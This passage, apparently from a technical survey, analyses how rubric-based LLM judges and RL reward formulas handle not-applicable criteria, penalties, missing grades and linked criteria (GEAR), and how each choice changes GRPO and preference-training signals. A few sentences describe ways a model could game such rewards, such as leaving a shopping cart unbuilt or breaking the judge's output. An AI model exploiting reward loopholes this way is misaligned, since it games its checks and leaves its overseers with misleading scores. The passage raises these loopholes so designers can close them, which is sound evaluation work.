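The judge may also give a score where N/A would fit better. One DEER task asks for a report on when value iteration, a planning algorithm, converges. The ethics dimension includes neutral handling of topics such as politics, race and gender, which such a report has no reason to mention. If the judge gives the report a 10 for neutrality, it is applying the pass rule to that item, regardless of how the averaging formula handles N/A.

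*Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) drops items from its human evaluation when the test environment causes them to fail. The benchmark asks models to build web pages, and its machine judge gives one overall score for functionality and one for aesthetics. To check that judge, human annotators mark 16 items as pass or fail. Exemption rules cover failures caused by the environment, such as a login that fails because there is no server or a payment button that fails because there is no payment service. Cookie-Bench removes exempt items from both the sum and the count, so they do not lower the score. A page that passes seven of the nine functionality items, with one of its two failures exempt, gets 7/8 = 0.88 instead of 7/9 = 0.78.

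These exemptions are closer to "cannot be assessed" than to N/A, since a payment button is relevant to an online shop. Dropping the item seems fair as long as the model could not have done better. The rules ensure this by allowing no exemption for anything the page could do with made-up data or the browser's own storage. Without that limit, a model could leave a shopping cart unbuilt and have the item dropped because there is no server.

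### Equal shares for each patient

A rubric written for one case can leave out inapplicable criteria from the start. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. Specialists wrote reusable templates, and a model helped fill them in with facts from each patient's record. A conditional template became a criterion only if documented facts supported it. The specialists then reviewed the results.

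Each response gets a separate score from 0 to 100 on five dimensions, including decision quality and safety. If $n$ criteria apply on a dimension, each is worth $100/n$ points. A response earns the full share for each criterion it meets and nothing for an omission. On three of the dimensions, an outright error subtracts half a share, and some criteria allow half credit for a partial answer. Since Zhang and colleagues never combine the five scores, no weight moves between dimensions.

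Equal shares are easy to explain, but the same requirement can be worth 10 points for one patient and 25 for another. The benchmark has 17,688 criteria for 941 cases, an average of about 19 per case and fewer than four per dimension within a case. With four criteria, a judge that marks a met criterion as an error can lower the score by 37.5 points.

*SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) drops criteria without using an N/A label. The method trains a model on rubrics that a copy of the model writes for each prompt. It stores some good, middling and bad responses to the prompt and weights each criterion by how well it separates them. It drops criteria that stay among the least useful for three rounds in a row. A criterion that never applies to the prompt should get much the same verdict on every response, so this process would tend to remove it. It would also tend to remove a safety requirement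 that every response currently meets, because the verdicts on that requirement don't vary either.

### Small applicable sets make noisy scores

When ten equally weighted criteria apply, one wrong verdict moves the score by 0.10. When two apply, it moves the score by 0.50. If the judge gets each verdict wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, the standard error of the score, which is the typical size of the random error, is

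$$\text{SE}_{\text{judge}} = \sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}$$

so halving it takes four times as many criteria.

Realistic values of $e$ vary a lot. Poeltl and colleagues found their judge 96.4% accurate against human experts on 1,152 verdicts, so $e$ is about 0.036. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judge models mark the same research answers, and the two agreed on 78.5% of 2,793 verdicts. If both judges err equally often and independently, $e$ is about 0.12 for each.

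Some uncertainty would remain even with a perfect judge, because the criteria that apply are a small sample of what someone might have asked of the response. If the response would meet a fraction $p$ of all such requirements, the standard error of $m/n$ as an estimate of $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The last column below uses $p = 0.8$.

| Applicable criteria | Effect of one wrong verdict | Standard error, judge wrong 3.6% of the time | Standard error, judge wrong 12% of the time | Sampling error, perfect judge |
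|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Under the drop rule, we compare scores that have very different errors. If responses meet each applicable criterion independently with probability $p = 0.8$ and the judge is perfect, a response with two applicable criteria scores 1.0 about 64% of the time, while one with ten does so about 11% of the time. Training or selection that favors the top scorer will therefore often favor a response with few applicable criteria.

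Unequal weights add to the noise. If the weights $w_i$ sum to 1, the judge's standard error becomes $\sqrt{e(1-e)\sum w_i^2}$, and the rubric is as noisy as one with $1/\sum w_i^2$ equally weighted criteria. For responses D and E, this effective number of criteria is 6 if the dropped weight is shared equally and 3.3 if it stays in its category.

The same arithmetic helps explain a result from MBABench-2.0. With 105 to 126 equally weighted criteria and independent errors, a 96.4% accurate judge should produce a standard error of under 2 points out of 100. When Poeltl and colleagues graded 90 spreadsheets three times each, the standard deviation between gradings was 3.0 points, which is what a rubric with about 39 equally weighted criteria would produce. Unequal weights probably explain much of the gap, and correlated errors may explain some of it.

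If the important criteria don't apply, the judge's verdicts on the remaining criteria are also likely to be less reliable. Rao and Callison-Burch's two judges agreed on 74% of verdicts for the least important criteria and on about 81% for the rest.

Two yes-or-no criteria with equal weights also allow only three scores: 0, 0.5 and 1. Wang and colleagues get finer distinctions by using the judge's probability for "true" instead of its final answer. When they switched to plain yes-or-no verdicts, their smaller model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, fell from 49.8 to 46.7. They attribute the loss to ties between borderline responses. Using probabilities would not help when the judge is confident in a wrong answer.

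A standard statistical remedy for small samples is to add a few imaginary criteria with a typical success rate. With $a$ imaginary criteria worth $v$ each, the score becomes

$$S = \frac{m + a v}{n + a}$$

For $a = 2$ and $v = 0.75$, a response that meets two of two applicable criteria scores 0.875, the same as one that meets nine of ten. The fixed-value rule has the same form, except that $a$ is the number of N/A criteria, so it grows as fewer criteria apply. A small constant $a$ hardly changes a response's score when many criteria apply.

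### When a category or the whole rubric is empty

If every criterion in a category is N/A, the category has no remaining criteria to take the weight. MBABench-2.0 prevents this by including at least one universal criterion in every category. DEER marks the empty level N/A and averages the others. For the cancer patients, each dimension's average covers only the cases eligible for that dimension.

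*InvisibleBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that support caregivers, drops entire scoring dimensions, such as consistency over time, from some scenarios and increases the weights of the rest so that the maximum is still 100 points. A score of 80 may therefore reflect different abilities in different scenarios.

If every criterion is N/A, the drop formula gives 0/0. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday research tasks, states that the weights must have a positive total and that criteria with zero weight don't count. Its judge can only answer pass or fail, so the developers can check the total before any grading starts. When the judge can answer N/A, grading can reduce the total to zero, so the software has to check the total for every response.

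Many programmers would return 0 here just to avoid a crash. The same situation can arise in Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric, under its default SKIP setting, if the judge marks every criterion "cannot assess". Anyone who trains on such scores should find out what number the software returns in this case, because it will be used in training as a judgment of the response.

Suppose a rubric for sore-throat advice has three criteria, which check whether a response that recommends a medicine states its dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs. One response sensibly recommends rest and fluids, so no criterion applies. Another recommends a medicine but states only the dose, so it scores 0.33. If a response with no applicable criteria scores 0, the incomplete advice scores higher than the sensible answer, and training makes recommending a medicine more likely. The sensible answer also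 ties with one that recommends a medicine and omits all three details.

When no criteria apply to a response, returning 0 makes the drop rule the same as the zero rule. Returning 1 makes it the same as the pass rule and rewards the model for avoiding every condition that would make a criterion apply. If no criteria apply to any response in the group, either value leaves the ranking unchanged but distorts the average reward in the training logs.

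Discarding the response avoids teaching either lesson, but then training cannot reinforce the sensible answer, and average scores cover only responses to which at least one criterion applied. It is usually better to include a criterion that applies to every response. If the rubric also had a criterion for giving suitable advice for a mild sore throat, the judge would have something to grade in every answer.

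### When too many grades are missing

Missing grades can also leave a rubric with no criteria to score. SERPO drops missing grades from the calculation and gives a response a reward of 0 if more than 20% of its grades are missing or no valid criterion remains.

The threshold prevents a response from earning a high reward based on only one or two remaining grades. It also removes any benefit from writing something that makes the judge's output unusable. But the reward drops abruptly when too many grades are missing. With 15 criteria, SERPO's maximum, a response can lose three grades and still receive a normal reward, while a fourth missing grade reduces the reward to 0. With four criteria, one missing grade reduces it to 0.

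The highest rate of missing grades in He and colleagues' main tests was about 0.4%. If grades went missing independently at that rate, a response with four criteria would lose its whole reward about once in 60 times. A response with eight criteria would have to be missing two grades to lose its reward, which would happen about once in 2,000 times. Real failures may cluster, since a judge server that goes down can lose many grades at once.

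When the judge is at fault, retrying it is a better first step than giving a reward of 0. Wang and colleagues allow the HealthBench grader up to five attempts in their final evaluation. If the retries also fail, discarding the response loses one training example but avoids training the model on an incorrect reward.

SERPO's judge answers only true or false, so its 20% limit on missing grades never applies to N/A verdicts. A developer who copied the limit into a system with an N/A option would have to count N/A verdicts separately from missing grades. Otherwise, a typical response graded with Roy and colleagues' reusable rubric would get a reward of 0 regardless of quality, because about 42% of that rubric's criteria are N/A for a typical prompt.

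## Penalties and criteria that depend on other criteria

The four scoring rules apply only after someone marks a criterion N/A. This often doesn't happen with negative criteria, which subtract points for faults. For example, an answer that recommends no medicine cannot state a wrong dose, so a judge looking for a wrong dose reports that there is none. How that verdict affects the score depends on whether the designer wrote the criterion as a fault to penalize or a fault to avoid.

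### One fault written two ways

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEXRUBRIC*, score answers to open-ended Chinese legal questions against 12,337 criteria that legal experts wrote. Each criterion has a weight $w_j$ between −10 and 10 points, negative for faults. If $c_j$ is 1 when the response matches the criterion's description and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j \max(w_j, 0)}$$

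*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the same formula as standard and applies it to the medical benchmark HealthBench. Because the denominator contains only positive points, a fault that does not occur does not change the score, whether the response avoided the fault or the fault could not have occurred.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, count an avoided fault as 1 and add its points, as a positive number, to both the numerator and the denominator of their baseline reward.

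Suppose a sore-throat rubric has 10 positive points and one fault, stating a wrong dose, worth 5. Three responses each earn 6 of the 10 positive points.

| Response | "States a wrong dose", −5 | "Avoids stating a wrong dose", +5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a medicine, right dose | 6/10 = 0.60 | 11/15 = 0.73 |
| Recommends a medicine, wrong dose | 1/10 = 0.10 | 6/15 = 0.40 |
| Recommends no medicine | 6/10 = 0.60 | 11/15 = 0.73 |

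Both wordings treat the medicine-free answer as if it had got the dose right, which amounts to the pass rule. They also rank the responses identically. If $W$ is the total of the positive points and $d$ is the size of the penalty, then

$$S_{\text{avoid}} = \frac{W\,S_{\text{penalty}} + d}{W + d}$$

Since $W$ and $d$ are the same for every response to the prompt, the penalty and the avoidance criterion give identical advantages under GRPO. Their absolute scores differ, however. An empty answer gets 0 with the penalty and 0.33 with the avoidance criterion, so prompts with many avoidance criteria look easier than they are. The advantages can differ too if the software cuts negative scores off at 0, as Autorubric does.

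The two wordings come apart once the judge can answer N/A. Here is the medicine-free answer again, with an N/A verdict on the dose.

| Rule | Penalty | Avoidance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Zero | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| One half | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Drop | 0.60 | 0.60 |

For the penalty, the pass, zero and drop rules give the same score, because adding nothing is already the best result a penalty allows. For the avoidance criterion, the zero rule gives the answer that mentions no medicine 0.40, the same score as the answer with the wrong dose. A designer who reworded a rubric's penalties as avoidance criteria and left the N/A setting on "zero" would start lowering the scores of responses for faults they could not have contained.

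### When the wording and the sign disagree

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, train a model that answers questions about images. They too write each fault as something to avoid and record a 1 when the response avoids it, but they give the criterion a weight of −1 or −2 and leave it out of the sum, so avoiding the fault earns nothing. A response that commits the fault loses all the credit from the positive criteria and the reward for a correct final answer.

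Tian and colleagues base half of their reward on the final answer and half on the rubric, with a separate reward for formatting. A response with the right answer and 80% of the positive rubric weight gets 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, but a single confirmed fault reduces that to 0. If the judge wrongly reported a fault 3.6% of the time, which was the overall error rate of the spreadsheet judge in MBABench-2.0, a response checked for one such fault would wrongly get 0 about once in 28 times. The veto requires a confirmed violation, so a judge call that fails does not trigger it.

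In an ordinary sum, a negative weight on an avoidance criterion penalizes a response for avoiding the fault. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its data format with a rubric for chest pain. Three criteria reward good advice with 2, 2 and 1 points. A fourth, "Avoids providing unsafe medication instructions", has a weight of −2. The score is the sum of the signed points for every criterion the response satisfies. If this rule is applied literally, a careful answer that satisfies all four criteria scores 5 − 2 = 3, while the same answer with dangerous medication advice added scores 5.

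The example is only an illustration, and a judge might still apply the criterion as the designer intended. But the mistake is easy to make when converting a data set from one convention to another, and it raises no error. A simple check is to add the fault by hand to a good response and confirm that the score goes down.

### What judges are told about faults

A judge can make the same mistake even when the rubric is consistent, by marking a criterion "met" because the response is good. The judge prompt in LEXRUBRIC includes several paragraphs to prevent this. Under these instructions, the judge should decide whether the response matches the description and ignore whether matching is desirable. In one example, a dismissed employee gets sound advice, and the criterion is that the response gives clearly wrong or misleading legal information. The correct verdict is false, so no points are deducted.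 A negative criterion may also mention what a good answer would contain, which the judge should use only to understand the fault. A final line states whether the criterion is negative.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tell Autorubric's judge whether each criterion is positive or negative, but the judge's task is the same for both. Yazdani and colleagues instead write a separate prompt for faults, then reverse the verdict in software.

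The LEXRUBRIC judge must also answer false when a match is too vague or would take several steps of inference. When the judge is in doubt, a response therefore loses the points for a positive criterion but avoids the penalty for a negative one. For example, if an answer recommends "a couple of tablets every few hours", a strict judge may be unable to establish that the dose is wrong, so the penalty does not apply. If the same judge is asked whether the answer avoids a wrong dose, it may be unable to establish that either, so the answer loses the credit. Rewording the criterion changes what the judge must establish, which changes the verdicts, so the formula relating the two scores no longer holds.

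Pairing a positive criterion with a negative one can distinguish a wrong answer from silence. One LEXRUBRIC question asks whether a man who kept a misdelivered flying disc committed fraud. A response earns 7 points for rejecting the fraud claim and loses 5 for saying that his refusal to return the disc was fraud. If we treat the two criteria as exact opposites, a correct position scores 7, silence 0 and a wrong position −5. An unsure model then raises its average score by taking a position only if it is right more than 5/12 of the time, or about 42%. Without the penalty, guessing would raise its average score whenever it had any chance of being right.

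### Rubrics made only of penalties

If a rubric has no positive criteria, the usual formula divides by zero. In this case, Autorubric starts at 1 and subtracts the share of the total penalty weight that the response incurs. With penalties of 15, 10 and 5, a response that has only the 10-point fault scores $1 - 10/30 = 0.67$. An empty answer scores 1.0 unless one of the faults is an omission.

Chen and colleagues report a separate score for each of six dimensions, such as legal accuracy and safety. If a question has only penalties in a dimension, they exclude that question from the dimension's average, but the penalties still count toward the question's overall score.

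Under Autorubric's default SKIP setting, which applies the drop rule, an ordinary rubric can become penalty-only during grading. The Industrial Revolution rubric, for example, has Causes (30), Effects (30), Structure (12), Britain (8) and Errors (−15). If the judge cannot assess the first three, a response that fails Britain but contains no errors scores 0/8 = 0. If the judge cannot assess Britain either, only the penalty remains, and the score rises to 1.0. If the judge cannot assess Errors as well, no criteria remain and the formula returns 0.

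Even in less extreme cases, dropping positive criteria increases the effect of every penalty. The Errors penalty normally subtracts 15/80 = 0.19 from the score. When Effects is dropped, the same penalty subtracts 15/50 = 0.30, although the errors are no worse.

### Penalties for leaving something out

The faults discussed so far are things a response does, and a response loses no points for a fault it couldn't commit. That rule fails when the fault is an omission. In their fault prompt, Yazdani and colleagues instruct the judge to report a fault if the response "fails to include what the pitfall requires". For example, a rubric might penalize a response for not mentioning uncertainty about a diagnosis. If a response only explains how to book an appointment, a judge can correctly report that omission, and the formula subtracts points even though the response contains no diagnosis.

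Lv and colleagues call it false credit propagation when a criterion adds or subtracts points even though the condition that would justify them is absent. This affects positive criteria too, as when a response gets the evidence wrong but still earns credit for using it well. They propose GEAR (Graphical Event Aggregation for Rubric rewards), which links criteria so that the verdict on a parent criterion can reduce the effect of a child criterion. Each link has a retention factor $\lambda$, the share of the child's effect that remains when the parent certainly fails. The examples below come from their instructions for building the links.

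| Link | $\lambda$ | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | 0.6 | Suggests a likely muscle strain | Adds that warm compresses may help |
| Strong prerequisite | 0.2 | Explains that the patient's potassium is normal | Concludes that low potassium is an unlikely cause |
| Activation | 0.0 | Mentions that the patient is pregnant | Recommends a medicine that is unsafe in pregnancy |

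Only activation links concern N/A. When a prerequisite fails, the child criterion still applies, but the response deserves less credit for it.

The judge gives each criterion a probability $p_i$ that its description fits the response. GEAR leaves criteria without parents unchanged and works down the links, computing an adjusted probability for each child:

$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{parents of } i} \left( \hat{q}_j + (1 - \hat{q}_j)\,\lambda_{ji} \right)$$

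A parent's factor is 1 if the parent certainly holds, which leaves the child's probability unchanged, and $\lambda$ if it certainly fails. The reward is the usual weighted sum, with $\hat{q}_i$ in place of the verdicts, divided by the total positive points.

Suppose a rubric has 10 positive points, some for giving specific clinical advice, and a 4-point penalty for not mentioning uncertainty. An activation link runs from the advice criterion to the penalty.

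| Response | Gives advice ($p$) | Omits uncertainty ($p$) | Deduction without links | $\hat{q}$ for the penalty | Deduction with GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to book an appointment | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Gives a diagnosis with no caveat | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.32 |

Without the link, both responses lose 0.36. With it, the booking answer loses almost nothing, while the overconfident diagnosis still loses most of the 0.36.

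The activation link can fail in the pregnancy example because the judge scores every criterion, including the parent, on the response. A response that overlooks the pregnancy and recommends the unsafe medicine fails the parent criterion, "Mentions that the patient is pregnant", which switches off the penalty when it is most needed. Whether the patient is pregnant is a fact about the prompt, so it would be safer to settle it before grading, as the task authors do in MBABench-2.0.

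### How GEAR performed

Lv and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HealthBench, WritingBench (long-form writing) and PLawBench (legal case analysis). They compared GEAR with flat aggregation, which ignores the links, and with hard gating, which uses the same links but makes each one all-or-nothing. Only the reward calculation differed. Qwen3-8B built the links from the prompt and rubric before training and judged the responses during training. The larger Qwen3-32B graded the trained models on held-out prompts. The scores below are averages over three training runs.

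| Model and reward | HealthBench-500 | WritingBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, flat | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard gating | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GEAR | **62.9** | **79.6** | **75.2** |
| Llama-3.1-8B, flat | 54.1 | 76.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hard gating | 53.0 | 72.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GEAR | **62.5** | **82.4** | **76.9** |

GEAR outscores flat aggregation by 5.5 to 8.4 points, and the standard deviations between runs are all below 1 point. It also outscores flat aggregation under the benchmarks' own grading procedures. On the official HealthBench setup with GPT-4.1 as the judge, GEAR averaged 61.5 across the two models, compared with 55.2 for flat aggregation and 53.6 for hard gating.

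This works only if the links are meaningful. When Lv and colleagues rewired them at random, Qwen's HealthBench score was 55.8, slightly below flat aggregation. With the original links but a single retention factor for all of them, it was 60.4. Two annotators checked 180 links and found 91.7% valid. The link type was correct for 87.3% of the valid links, so about 80% of the 180 were both valid and correctly typed. The check could not detect links the model had missed.

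A separate diagnostic measures false credit. It averages how much the child still moves the reward across all links where the judge gives the child a probability of at least 0.5 and the parent less than 0.5. The average was 0.0922 for flat aggregation, 0.0032 for GEAR and 0 for hard gating. These figures use the same links and judge scores as GEAR, so they mostly confirm that the formula works as designed. On 300 cases that people labeled independently, the reduction was smaller but still large, from 0.082 to 0.010.

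In the diagnostic, GEAR kept only 3.5% of the false credit given under flat aggregation, but a child whose only parent is a prerequisite always keeps at least 20% of its credit. Such children can therefore account for at most about a sixth of that false credit. The rest must have involved activation links or children with several parents.

### Why hard gating did worse than no gating

Hard gating removed all the false credit in the diagnostic but produced the worst models. One reason is that it treats weak prerequisites as if they were activation links. For example, advice to use warm compresses may be useful even if the response doesn't name a muscle strain, but the response keeps none of the credit under hard gating and at least 60% under GEAR.

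Judging errors also spread from a criterion to those that depend on it, whereas flat aggregation confines each error to its own criterion. Suppose a child has three criteria above it in a chain, the response meets all three, and the judge gets each verdict wrong 12% of the time, independently. Then at least one gate closes wrongly in $1 - 0.88^3 \approx 32\%$ of cases, regardless of the verdict on the child. Chains like this are probably common, since the average HealthBench rubric had 11.5 criteria and 10.9 links.

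A second measure in the diagnostic fits this explanation. Where the judge supported both parent and child, hard gating kept 19% of the child's score on average, and GEAR kept 27%. A gate whose only parent is satisfied should keep the full score, so other criteria further up must have closed many of the gates. GEAR's 27% is also surprisingly low, although it kept 65% on the cases labeled by people, compared with 23% for hard gating.

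Lv and colleagues also varied how strongly GEAR suppresses children. Raising each retention factor to the fourth power suppresses them almost fully, reducing 0.6 to 0.13 and 0.2 to almost nothing. Qwen's average score over the three benchmarks fell from 72.6 to 68.0, still above flat aggregation (66.4) and hard gating (64.0). Strong suppression alone therefore does not explain hard gating's low score. Much of the remaining 4-point gap probably comes from turning the judge's probabilities into yes-or-no gates, so that a parent at 0.45 closes the gate completely instead of partly.

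A designer can get some of the benefit without linking criteria. Lv and colleagues wrote the conditions into the child criteria themselves and went back to flat aggregation. For instance, the uncertainty penalty could become "Gives clinical advice without mentioning uncertainty", which a booking answer cannot trigger. This raised the average score across both models and all three benchmarks from 66.5 to 70.2. GEAR scored 73.3, so clearer wording accounted for more than half of its gain.

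### The zero rule inside GEAR

GEAR changes the numerator but never the denominator. When an activation parent fails, GEAR does not apply the penalties below it, and it scores the positive criteria below it by the zero rule.

If the original sore-throat rubric had an activation link from "Recommends a medicine", worth no points itself, to the dose criterion, GEAR would multiply the dose credit of a medicine-free answer by 0, even if the judge passed the answer on that criterion. The score would fall from 1.0 to 0.65. The same failed condition that excuses a response from a penalty therefore also removes its credit for a positive criterion. This effect is somewhat limited because Lv and colleagues allow activation links to lead only to penalties and to criteria that count as helpful extras, not to core requirements.

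GEAR could follow the drop rule instead. Let $a_i$ be the product of $\hat{q}_j$ over a criterion's activation parents, or 1 if it has none. The reward would then be

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i \hat{q}_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i a_i}$$

The medicine-free answer would score 1.3/1.3 = 1.0. Under the pass rule, the denominator would stay fixed and the numerator would gain $w_i(1 - a_i)$ for each positive criterion. The drop version would need care with penalties, since the same penalty lowers the score more when the denominator is smaller.

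The experiments tested neither version, because flat aggregation, hard gating, GEAR and the rewritten criteria all divide by the same total of positive points. GEAR's lead is good evidence against counting a criterion's points when its condition has failed, but it doesn't show whether a positive criterion should then earn zero, earn full credit or be left out of the total.

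## What the scoring rule does to the training signal

GEAR's experiments did not settle what a positive criterion should earn when its condition fails. In ordinary GRPO training, the choice often makes no difference, because the pass, zero, fixed-value and drop rules all produce the same advantages when the same criteria are N/A for every response to a prompt. This equivalence depends on several details of the training method, and it fails when the responses differ in which criteria apply.

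### Why the rules cancel

Take a prompt with $N$ equally weighted criteria, of which the same $n$ apply to every response. Response $i$ meets $m_i$ of them, so its drop score is $d_i = m_i/n$. The other three scores are

$$S_{\text{zero}} = \frac{n}{N}\,d_i \qquad S_v = \frac{v(N-n)}{N} + \frac{n}{N}\,d_i \qquad S_{\text{pass}} = \frac{N-n}{N} + \frac{n}{N}\,d_i$$

Each has the form $a + b\,d_i$, where $b = n/N$ is positive and neither $a$ nor $b$ varies between responses. If the drop scores have mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the new scores have mean $a + b\bar d$ and standard deviation $b\sigma$. The advantage is then

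$$\frac{(a + b\,d_i) - (a + b\,\bar d)}{b\,\sigma} = \frac{d_i - \bar d}{\sigma}$$

which is the advantage under the drop rule. Subtracting the mean removes $a$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes $b$. With unequal weights, $n/N$ becomes the share of the total weight that applies, and the proof is otherwise the same.

*MO-GRPO* (2025) proves this for rewards in general. *SetGRPO* (2026) also checked stored groups of responses and found that shifting the rewards and rescaling them by a positive factor did not systematically change the coefficients used in training.

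Suppose four of ten criteria apply, and four responses meet one, two, three and four of them.

| Criteria met | Drop | Pass | Zero | One half | Advantage under every rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.45 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | +1.34 |

The average reward in the training logs would be 0.85 under the pass rule and 0.25 under the zero rule, although the model is equally good in both cases. A designer whose N/A criteria are all of this kind can choose whichever rule makes the logs easiest to read.

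The proof assumes that the remaining criteria keep their relative weights, so it does not cover schemes like MBABench-2.0's, which keep a dropped criterion's weight inside its category.

### Methods that keep the scale

Some training methods subtract a mean but do not divide by the group's standard deviation, so $b$ remains in the advantage. One is Dr. GRPO. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), it removes both that division and a normalization by length. Another is RLOO, which subtracts the average of the other responses' rewards from each reward. With RLOO, the response that meets all four applicable criteria has an advantage of 0.50 under the drop rule and 0.20 under the other three rules.

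The drop rule's signal is 2.5 times stronger because $N/n = 10/4$. This factor is the same for every response to the prompt, so it acts as a weight on the prompt. A prompt's range of possible rewards shrinks with the share of criteria that apply under the other rules, but stays the same under the drop rule. The factor is 1.7 at the 58% applicability of Roy and colleagues' reusable rubric, but it would be 20 if only one of 20 criteria applied. A factor that large seems hard to justify because it gives the most influence to the prompts with the noisiest scores.

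Dividing by a standard deviation for the whole batch does not solve this. In *ViRA*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) train agents that zoom into very large photos, and they deliberately give some groups of responses more weight than others. Dividing each group by its own scale would cancel that weight, so they divide every advantage by the root mean square of all advantages in the batch. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the same cancellation for KAPPO, a method that adjusts the scale of rewards prompt by prompt. GRPO cancels the adjustment, but subtracting only the mean preserves it.

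An N/A rule's scale factor survives in the same way, even if nobody intended it. Suppose a batch contains the group above and a second prompt to which all ten criteria apply, with rewards of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. After division by the batch's root mean square, the best responses to the first and second prompts have advantages of 1.48 and 1.19 under the drop rule. Under the other three rules, the advantages are 0.85 and 1.70, so the choice of rule changes which prompt influences the model more.

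*CorrGRPO* (2026) analyzes how such rescaling affects the gradient, the change in the model's parameters that training calculates from the rewards. Rescaling one group's advantages changes the length of that group's gradient but not its direction. But training adds up the gradients of many groups, and the total can change direction if the groups' factors differ. Even one factor shared by all groups would alter the balance between the reward and any KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving too far from its starting point.

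The cancellation in ordinary GRPO is not quite exact, because most software adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This is why *RuACT* describes the cancellation as holding "up to $\epsilon$". *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) sets the constant at 0.000001, which would make the advantages in the four-response example differ between rules by less than 0.00001. A constant of 0.1 would reduce the top advantage from 1.34 to 0.99 under the drop rule and to 0.71 under the others. *PAPO* (2026) instead divides by the larger of the standard deviation and the constant, so the constant has no effect unless the standard deviation falls below it.

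### Clipping, thresholds and added rewards

The proof also assumes that the rubric score is not changed before the advantage is computed. Fan and Yoon's system does change it, first by limiting it to between 0 and 1, as Autorubric does. Suppose that four of ten one-point criteria apply, along with a 2-point penalty, and that two responses both incur the penalty. One response meets one criterion and the other meets none. Under the zero and drop rules, both scores are negative, so both become 0 and the difference between the responses disappears. Under the pass rule, they score 0.50 and 0.40, because the credit for N/A criteria keeps both scores above 0.

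Their system then caps the score at a second number, which measures how well the evidence supports the response's claims as a whole. If that number were 0.6 for all four responses in the earlier table, every pass score would become 0.6 and the group would provide no training signal. The zero scores would not change, because they run from 0.10 to 0.40.

Fixed thresholds cause a similar problem. In *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) group criteria into capabilities and measure the model's weakness in each as the shortfall from a score of 0.75, divided by 0.75. For the averages in the four-response example, this formula gives 67% under the zero rule, 17% under the drop rule and 0% under the pass rule. Comparing rewards within a group avoids this. One baseline in the RuACT experiments discards a group only when all its rewards are equal, which happens under all four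 rules or under none.

When a second reward is added, the scoring rule can change which response ranks higher. Fan and Yoon add 0.3 times the share of factual questions that a small reader model can answer from the response alone. Suppose one response meets all four applicable criteria and lets the reader answer 40% of the questions, while another meets three criteria and lets it answer 90%. Under the drop rule, the first wins by 1.12 to 1.02. Under the zero rule, the second wins by 0.57 to 0.52, and it also wins under the pass and one-half rules. These three rules shrink the rubric's range, so the other reward counts for more. *MO-GRPO* proves that rescaling one part of a summed reward can reverse the order. To prevent this, it standardizes each reward separately before adding them, which restores the cancellation.

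Fan and Yoon also pair each prompt with a version that changes one relevant fact, such as the patient's age, and compare eight responses to each version as a single group of 16. The changed fact can make a criterion inapplicable, so N/A labels can differ within the group even when they depend only on the prompt. They handle this by giving each version its own rubric, which amounts to the drop rule.

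The other rules would do worse here. Suppose ten criteria apply to the original and five to the changed version, and responses meet 60% of the applicable criteria on both. Under the drop rule, both versions average 0.60. Under the pass rule, the changed version's average rises to 0.80, so most of its responses get positive advantages whatever their quality. Over many samples, the effect of this shift should largely cancel, because making some responses to a prompt more likely makes others less likely. With eight samples, the shift adds a good deal of noise.

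### Choosing pairs for preference training

Some methods use rubric scores only to choose between two responses. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) introduced one such method, Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF). It samples two responses to each prompt, and a judge scores each response from 0 to 100 on every checklist item. Direct preference optimization then trains the model to prefer the response with the higher weighted average score.

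RLCF trains only on the 40% of response pairs with the greatest difference on at least one checklist item. If an item is N/A for both responses, giving it any fixed score produces a difference of zero, and dropping it removes it from the comparison. The other items' scores don't depend on the denominator, so all four rules keep the same pairs. They also choose the same winner, because they rank the responses in the same order. Compressed scores therefore have no effect on RLCF as originally run.

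The way not-applicable criteria are scored would matter if pairs were selected by the gap between their overall scores. Suppose four of ten criteria apply to one prompt, and its two responses meet one and three of those four. The gap is 0.50 under the drop rule and 0.20 under the others. For a second prompt, all ten criteria apply and the responses meet four and seven, so the gap is 0.30 under every rule. If there is room for only one pair, the drop rule selects the first and the other rules select the second.

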